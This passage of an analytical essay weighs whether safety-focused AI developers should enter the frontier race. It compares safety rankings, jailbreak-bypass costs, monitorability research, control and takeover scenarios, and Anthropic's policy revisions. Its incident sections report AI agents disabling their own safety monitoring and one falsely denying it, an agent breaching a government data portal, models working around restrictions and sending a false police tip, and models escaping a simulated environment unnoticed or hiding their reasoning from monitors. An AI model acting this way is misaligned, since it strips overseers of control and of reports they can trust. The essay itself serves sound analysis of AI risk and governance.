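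Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in one respect. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. In 2015 Altman had written that stopping AI was almost definitely impossible. The new proposal treats the most dangerous steps as ones developers could choose not to take, though it also describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. It doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what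 happens if a lab breaks the rules.

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. An agreement is also less likely to hold when more developers are involved. Suppose all of them sign one and each is 90% likely to keep it, independently of the others. With five developers, each faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will break it, which is low enough for a developer with the original numbers to hold back. With nine, the chance is 57%, and the same developer would go ahead.

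A developer can still make its own restraint conditional. Anthropic's policy includes commitments to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A developer that makes such a promise gives up little if the others refuse, and it removes one reason for them to expect that it will act regardless of what they do. In the example with two developers, matching promises would keep both from acting if each could check the other's conduct well enough to lower its estimate of q below 0.5.

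## How much safety practice varies among frontier developers

The case for safety-focused entry assumes that developers' practices differ in ways that affect the outcome. Several groups that compared developers in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree about which companies rank near the top, but much of their evidence is about what companies publish, which is easier to observe than what they do.

### The AI Safety Index

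The Future of Life Institute released the broadest comparison, its AI Safety Index, in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. They relied mainly on public material such as model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, each in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

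| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | D | Yes |
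| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

The overall score also includes a domain for existential safety, in which no company got above a D+.

The companies' testing differs most in whether they document it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish structured tests for dangerous capabilities, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI had done some testing, but one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in it, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

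The top three scores hardly changed from the previous edition. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Further down, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Fourth and eighth place were only 0.19 points apart in December, so some of this reshuffling could be noise. The gap between third and fourth place, 0.91 points in December and 0.69 in July, seems less likely to be noise, although mostly the same reviewers graded both editions.

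The current-harms domain depends least on what companies say about themselves. It combines outside safety benchmarks with each company's record on incidents, privacy, military work and a few other matters. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind here, and well above Meta and xAI. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. They also pointed to lawsuits linking OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's products to users' deaths. If the whole index measured outcomes this way, the Chinese companies might look much closer to the leaders.

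### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the protections it says it will apply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "may consider." Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but the raters' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

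A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. The leaders therefore fall well short of what the industry has already shown to be possible, and the differences between companies are small compared with their distance from a perfect score. The companies differ more on particular subjects. On measures that would contain a risk, such as security, filters and monitoring, Anthropic scored 41%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%.

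Raters disagree on whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its policy describes threats in more detail and leaves less to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both ratings could be right, because a company can do a lot of safety work while committing to little in its policy.

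A developer can also do less than its policy promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies would keep every commitment, so they may have overrated those that write good policies but don't follow them.

Their ratings also provide less independent support for the AI Safety Index than they seem to, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain, though its reviewers decided the grades. Stelling and colleagues rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Several leading developers have since weakened their promises to pause, so these scores are somewhat out of date.

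### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

Attacking a model tests its developer's conduct more directly, because a better-written policy won't improve the result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to defeat the safeguards of four models. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions, looking for a general bypass, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

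| Model | Developer | Developer's index score | Estimated cost of a general bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.66 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.28 | None found below about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 0.65 | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |

The developers rank in the same order here as in the index, but the gaps between them are different. Google DeepMind's index score is close to OpenAI's and three times xAI's, while its model's result in this test was much closer to Grok's than to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Good documents and research evidently don't guarantee strong safeguards on a particular model.

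The figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many bypasses. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so the two models that passed may still have weaknesses. Claude Fable 5 had failed in public only weeks earlier. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity bypass prompted US export controls on the model in June, and that Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing the problem. FAR.AI may also have working relationships with companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release.

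Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* also reports large differences across 15 models, with persistent attacks succeeding between 8% and 88% of the time. The rate was 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4. But switching on one Grok model's reasoning mode lowered its rate by 45 percentage points, so one company's choice of settings can matter more than the difference between two companies.

Gaps in safeguards may not last long. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. F5, which sells security products, ranks a later xAI model, Grok 4.7, third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 ran a different test, so its ranking doesn't prove that xAI fixed the weaknesses in Grok 4.5, but it suggests that an A_i estimated in July could be wrong by the end of the year.

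Strong safeguards on one model also prevent less misuse when a similar model is easier to misuse. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, and if Grok is capable enough for the purpose, Anthropic's safeguards do little more than delay that person. They matter most when Claude can do something that weakly protected models can't.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from DeepSeek in 2025. It found them far more vulnerable than leading American models to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while carrying out a task. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests when testers used publicly known methods of bypassing safeguards,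 while the American models complied with 5 to 12%.

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, did better on some of these tests in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it and that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to help with ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

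*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is not among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, so the index may not capture the full range of safety practice. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off some safeguards on the American models they tested to measure the models' full capabilities, so the assessment can't show how well those safeguards would have worked.

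In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers but used the American models as their developers offer them to the public, with any extra filters in place. This fairly compares what an attacker can get, since the Chinese weights are public, but it compares the companies less fairly because Z.ai and DeepSeek may filter requests on their own services. CAISI is also part of an official effort to advance American leadership in AI, so confirmation from testers elsewhere would be useful.

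### Who publishes results and admits outsiders

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic is the only one of the nine to publish both a specification of how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

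Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for benchmarks of safety, fairness and similar qualities. It also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Even the leading companies give outsiders limited access. The index's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model made people better at causing serious harm. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which the reviewers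 criticised. Its rivals may do the same or worse without disclosing it.

Some disclosures describe actual decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, although tests had not clearly shown that the model needed them, the company could not rule out that it did. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning about chemical and biological risks. In both cases, the developer took a burdensome precaution in response to a test result, which is better evidence of careful practice than a policy promising such precautions.

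### What the grades can and cannot show

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Companies can also earn marks for being open, including for answering the institute's survey. These marks have little direct effect on the ranking. Leaving out the information-sharing domain would lower Anthropic's score to about 2.5, OpenAI's to 2.2 and Google DeepMind's to 1.8, but keep the nine companies in essentially the same order. The indirect effect of openness is harder to remove, because the reviewers also relied on published material in most other domains.

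The index's most important omission is probably the protection of model weights, since most safeguards depend on it. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on this protection because they rarely disclose the figure. Its reviewers could praise Google DeepMind for a policy that sets out security levels but couldn't check whether the security was in place. The index therefore has much more evidence about safeguards on use than about security against theft. It also has no separate indicator for how a developer uses its lead over rivals.

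The reviewers may also share a view of AI risk. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Stuart Russell wrote that "the capabilities race has become more extreme," and David Krueger called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous." Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

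The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate. It says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, warning that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff."

These opinions probably lower everyone's grades more than they change the order, with one exception. The indicators include whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down such risks, therefore loses marks partly for its opinions. But FAR.AI tested the models directly by attacking them and still found Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of xAI, so the reviewers' outlook can't explain the whole ranking.

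### Incidents at the two highest-ranked companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents after the index stopped collecting evidence. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

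Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and Fortune reports that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

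These incidents show that a company can rank highly without having firm control of its own models, which fits with the best grade being only a C+. The delays may be more revealing than the number of cases. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months, even though OpenAI had one of the highest grades for information sharing.

Counting disclosed incidents would be a poor way to compare these companies with lower-ranked ones. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and discloses 19, while another has 100 and discloses five. The first would look almost four times worse, despite having a fifth as many incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may be reluctant to share evidence that their safeguards are inadequate. Companies that run more agents will also tend to have more incidents,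 however careful they are.

Public records don't yet correct for this. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, covers English-language media and highly visible cases best. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a US government task force did not assign an official to set up incident reporting until October 2026. Until developers have to report the same kinds of incident within the same time, a company that discloses no incidents could be very careful or very secretive.

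### How well established the differences are

The evidence that developers differ is strongest for safeguards against misuse. In mid-2026, the estimated cost of a general bypass differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least protected of four leading closed models, and the choice of test seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Differences in openness are also well established, since anyone can check which companies have published test results or a safety framework.

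The claim that the more open companies are also more careful in private is an inference. It is probably right for Anthropic and OpenAI compared with xAI, because the companies' documents and the results of attacks on their models both support it. The inference is weaker for Google DeepMind, whose documents gave little indication of how easily a tester could defeat Gemini's safeguards. Hardly any public evidence shows which companies protect their model weights better in practice. Nobody has worked out how much harm a difference of one grade point prevents, so the scores can't simply be used as values of A_i.

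The case for entry depends on how much Anthropic differs from the developer that would otherwise have taken the step. The measured differences are large if that developer is xAI and small if it is OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI differ by 0.38 points on the index and one percentage point in the ratings of safety frameworks, and FAR.AI could not detect a difference in the cost of defeating their safeguards. If OpenAI were certain to take the same step and its A_i were equal to Anthropic's, the counterfactual value of Anthropic's step would be −K, because only the acceleration cost would be left.

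## Whether careful practice changes the outcome for very advanced AI

Today's developers differ in their test results and grades, but these come from models that people can still retrain or switch off. Much of the worry about AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. If such a system pursued goals of its own, its developer's filters and locked servers might do little to stop it.

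### The claim that the builder doesn't matter

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book. Lawfare quotes them as writing that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

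*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that modern techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. The argument doesn't assume that developers are greedy or sloppy. Good intentions don't help, because "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." People would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but in this account the first serious error could leave no chance to try again, and engineers don't understand these systems well enough to get them right the first time. The operators at Chernobyl neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor whose theory was well understood, while AI developers have no such manual to follow.

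To put this in numbers, write r_i for the probability that developer i loses control of a superintelligence it builds. Suppose keeping control is worth +10 to the world and losing it is worth −100. Then

V_i = 10 − 110r_i

Suppose developing a very advanced AI is worth 10 if the developer keeps control of it and −100 if the developer loses control. These values are invented, and many people would make the loss far larger. If a careful developer has a 99% chance of losing control and a careless one has a 99.9% chance, the expected values are −98.9 and about −99.9. Careful practice improves the expected value by about 1, but it remains close to −100 for both developers.

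If careful practice does not change the outcome, the step again has the same value whoever takes it, and the case for deference returns. A developer could no longer dismiss a rival's refusal as a sign of the rival's poor security. A careful developer would also have no grounds for proposing that everyone else stop while it continues.

Deference alone doesn't lead to a halt. If frontier developers pooled their estimates of C and the average was positive, the pessimists would have to give way. The average might well be positive, since people who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares are unlikely to run frontier companies. The case for a general halt also needs Yudkowsky and Soares's very low estimate of C, or at least enough doubt about C that the most optimistic company shouldn't be left to decide. They think stopping is possible and that the main obstacle is world leaders' failure to see the danger.

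The argument for reaching very advanced AI first fails on these numbers too. Even if a rival is certain to go ahead, the careful developer's entry has a benefit of only 1, minus the harm it does by speeding up the race. If that harm is 3, the net result is −2. If there is also a 10% chance that the rival would have held back, the net result falls to −12.

But this depends on loss of control being almost certain whichever developer acts. Suppose the probability is 80% for the careful developer and 95% for the rival. Their steps are then worth −78 and −94.5. If the rival is otherwise certain to act, the careful developer does 13.5 units of good by taking the step in its place, after subtracting the same harm from acceleration. Someone can therefore think that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe and still want the more careful company to build it.

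Critics doubt that the book establishes anything like that certainty. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that the book argues three premises at length but barely argues two equally important ones, and concludes that the book proves a fair bit less than it claims. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case lacks evidence and can't be tested. They have a stake in the dispute, since their own critics say their work will destroy the world.

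For this question, the weakest step in the argument is the inference that because nobody fully understands these systems, everyone who builds them faces nearly the same risk. Some doctors got better results than others long before anyone knew why their treatments worked. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that doctors learned from patients who died, whereas nobody would get to learn from losing control of a superintelligence. That is a good reply if the first failure is irreversible and weaker systems teach developers little about it, but both claims are disputed.

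### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt works on controlling untrusted AI systems at Redwood Research. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes plans for different levels of political will to prevent AI takeover, and adds a Plan E for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Who has to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in capabilities |
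| B | The US government | It secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading company | It spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands over to AIs quickly and perhaps roughly |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | It uses limited computing power to reduce risk, extract useful research and prepare for a handover |
| E | Almost nobody | The few concerned people try to build political will |

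Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. With the invented stakes above, the expected value of a step would be +2.3 under Plan A and −72.5 under Plan E. It would be positive only if the risk were below about 9%.

The difference of 68 percentage points is much more than any developer's A_i could be worth, because no company can arrange a treaty or make its rivals wait ten years. A company can only choose whether to behave as in Plan E, D or C, and even Plan C needs a lead, which depends on how fast its rivals move. Greenblatt's figures are also personal judgments, and part of the difference may not come from the plans. A world that can agree on Plan A may have had clearer warnings, or more competent institutions, than one stuck with Plan E.

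Greenblatt nevertheless recommends focusing on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. This recommendation can make sense even if Plan A would be far safer, provided that Plan A is unlikely and outsiders can do little to bring it about.

A later roadmap by Greenblatt and a co-author, summarised in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, works out Plan C in more detail. In this plan, the leading company is responsible enough to slow down for several months, and its rivals are one to twelve months behind. The company keeps scaling until its AIs could take over both AI research and safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It then hands them nearly all the work of building their successors, along with the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and the co-author still call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome." If that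 means more likely than not, good leadership and a short lead leave the risk closer to Greenblatt's 75% than to the 7%.

### What a careful leader does about the next developer

One failure might be enough for a takeover, so a careful developer that keeps control of its own system has dealt with only part of the risk. Suppose it has a 30% chance of losing control and its rival, which follows some months later, has a 70% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 79%, compared with 70% if only the rival builds a system. The careful developer therefore reduces the total risk by building its system only if it uses its lead to bring the rival's risk below about 57%.

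Greenblatt's roadmap describes four ways a careful leading developer could deal with the risk from its rivals. It could find a method of alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend) and give it to everyone, which works if the method takes so little extra effort that rivals will use it. It could keep outracing them, though its own precautions might slow it enough for them to catch up. It could press for regulation that stops them or makes them use the method. Or it could sabotage them, in the extreme case by taking over the world. A company that did this could still count as a careful developer, but many people would consider its takeover a catastrophe, however well it had aligned its AI.

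The roadmap also considers the opposite course, in which the leader stops, lets others overtake it, puts all its resources into safety research and offers them the results. This would be a costly signal that the danger is real. One objection is that rivals might not use the research, but the roadmap warns that this could be self-serving coming from a company that wants to stay ahead. It also says it is plausible that people will later see stopping as the obviously right choice, like refusing to take part in an atrocity even though someone with fewer scruples will step in, a choice similar to the one Williams's chemist faces.

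### Ten people in a careless company

Greenblatt's Plan D resembles a scenario that Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, described earlier in *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of caution. A developer at the highest level would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tried hard to get around the safety measures. The second level is a reasonable developer in a great rush. The third is a rushed developer that is incompetent at safety and unwilling to try. The fourth is a developer in a war for survival, which would consider losing to its own AI no worse than losing to the enemy.

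The ten people work for the rushed and unwilling developer. Shlegeris imagines that they have about 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence, so they can take only measures that place almost no burden on their colleagues. They could monitor how the company uses its own models, gather concrete evidence of danger, or do research towards a model that people could more safely defer to. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful.

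What the ten should do also depends on their company's position. If a careless company is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research the leader can adopt, instead of on the risks from their own models. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should just try to keep their own company's models from causing a disaster, because others can do the research.

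Commenters under the essay thought this too hopeful. One argued that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work. The same commenter put the team's likely share of computing power at 0.3%, but agreed that even this would allow some useful work. Others expected the company to keep the team away from its riskiest projects, or to stop hiring people like them. Ten people might manage something if they were well chosen and had political skill, but probably not if they were safety researchers picked at random.

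If Shlegeris is even partly right, a careful person may do more good at a careless company than at a careful one. A commenter in the discussion makes this point about Anthropic, where one more careful person would matter less because many others would already try to put reasonable safety techniques in place. This is a reason not to treat safety-focused entry as simply careful people gathering in one careful company.

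### What the leaders have to show so far

The Future of Life Institute gives AI companies a separate grade for existential safety, based on their strategy, internal monitoring and control, technical research and support for outside researchers. Its 2026 table gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. In the report's text, the institute says no company scores above a C−, which is true but makes the best grades sound higher than they are.

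The gap between companies is also smaller here than elsewhere. On the institute's number scale, Anthropic's grade is about 1.3 points above xAI's, the smallest difference in any of the six domains, compared with 3 points in governance. The gap is small partly because no company can score below an F. But the reviewers also found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher because of their research and support for other researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate."

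Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Monitoring is supposed to catch an AI that has the wrong goals before it does damage. A second model often reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their evidence comes from tests that AISI ran before models were released. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved.

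凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that when AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor in this test saw only the model's actions.

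A model from Anthropic, the company with the best overall safety score, was one of the harder ones to catch, which seems to weaken the idea that careful practice protects against loss of control. But AISI tested a version with its safeguards off, which still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The refusals may result from how Anthropic trained the model.

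Some of the decline seems to come with greater capability, whichever developer builds the model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported it in their own models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down. That part of the decline belongs in C, because every frontier developer wants better models. They also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning reveals. Developers have some choice about how they do both, so this part may belong in A_i, although a developer that avoided both would probably fall behind.

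Monitoring hasn't failed yet. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

### What would count as evidence

One way to get evidence on this disagreement without building a superintelligence is to compare how often models of similar capability from careful and careless developers pursue goals that nobody gave them. Suppose the rate is 2% for careful developers' models and 10% for careless developers' models. If the rates are 2% and 15% two generations later, careful practice is keeping up with capability, as the graded view requires. If both are above 20%, Yudkowsky and Soares look closer to the truth.

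Such results would be hard to trust if the models behaved differently when tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one AISI test. Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that a good record with weaker systems doesn't carry over to a superintelligence, which is why Barnett and colleagues call such arguments unfalsifiable. That complaint is only partly fair, because some evidence would count against their view. If a developer could repeatedly predict, before training a model, which unintended goals it would pick up, and could then remove those goals without just hiding them, it would have much of the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing. If models kept surprising even the most careful companies, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

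There is already good evidence that careful practice matters for misuse. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system remained vulnerable, but protection varied across companies, and it still varied in FAR.AI's attacks in 2026.

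Misuse filters have to stop people, while safeguards against loss of control have to work against the AI itself, which gets better at defeating them with each capability step. The same company can therefore have a large A_i for misuse and a small one for loss of control. It might be right to release a model that is good at cyberattacks before a careless rival does, but have no comparable reason to be the first to build superintelligence.

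## Whether developers keep their safety commitments once at the frontier

A developer's caution can improve the outcome only if it lasts until the developer takes the step. A company can weaken a written promise and still behave as before, or keep the wording and quietly do less. Changes to promises are much easier to track than changes in behavior, because companies publish their policies and anyone can compare the versions.

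Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first company safety framework of its kind and has the longest record. Anthropic has revised it many times since. The company also relies heavily on the argument that safety-focused developers should enter the frontier, so any drift from its commitments would be especially damaging to that argument.

### From a promise to pause to a recommendation for the industry

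The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out levels of capability and the protections each level would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it.

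Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, widened the exception to its promise to pause. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic said it might lower its own protections and would press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended on the least careful company near the frontier. If Anthropic had eight rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of matching its protections, all eight would do so only about 17% of the time.

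Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.2 no longer required the company's current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. This reason is plausible, but Anthropic eased the standard in the same month the standard first took effect.

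Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise to pause. It turned security strong enough to resist theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It also removed a lower threshold for automated research. Under that threshold, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

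Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections and did not lower any already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with stronger protections and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, set out any benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors,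 must approve the report. These rules turn much of the counterfactual calculation into a procedure, but they don't require Anthropic to address the acceleration cost K.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, keeps three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. The first two cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

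| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
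| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

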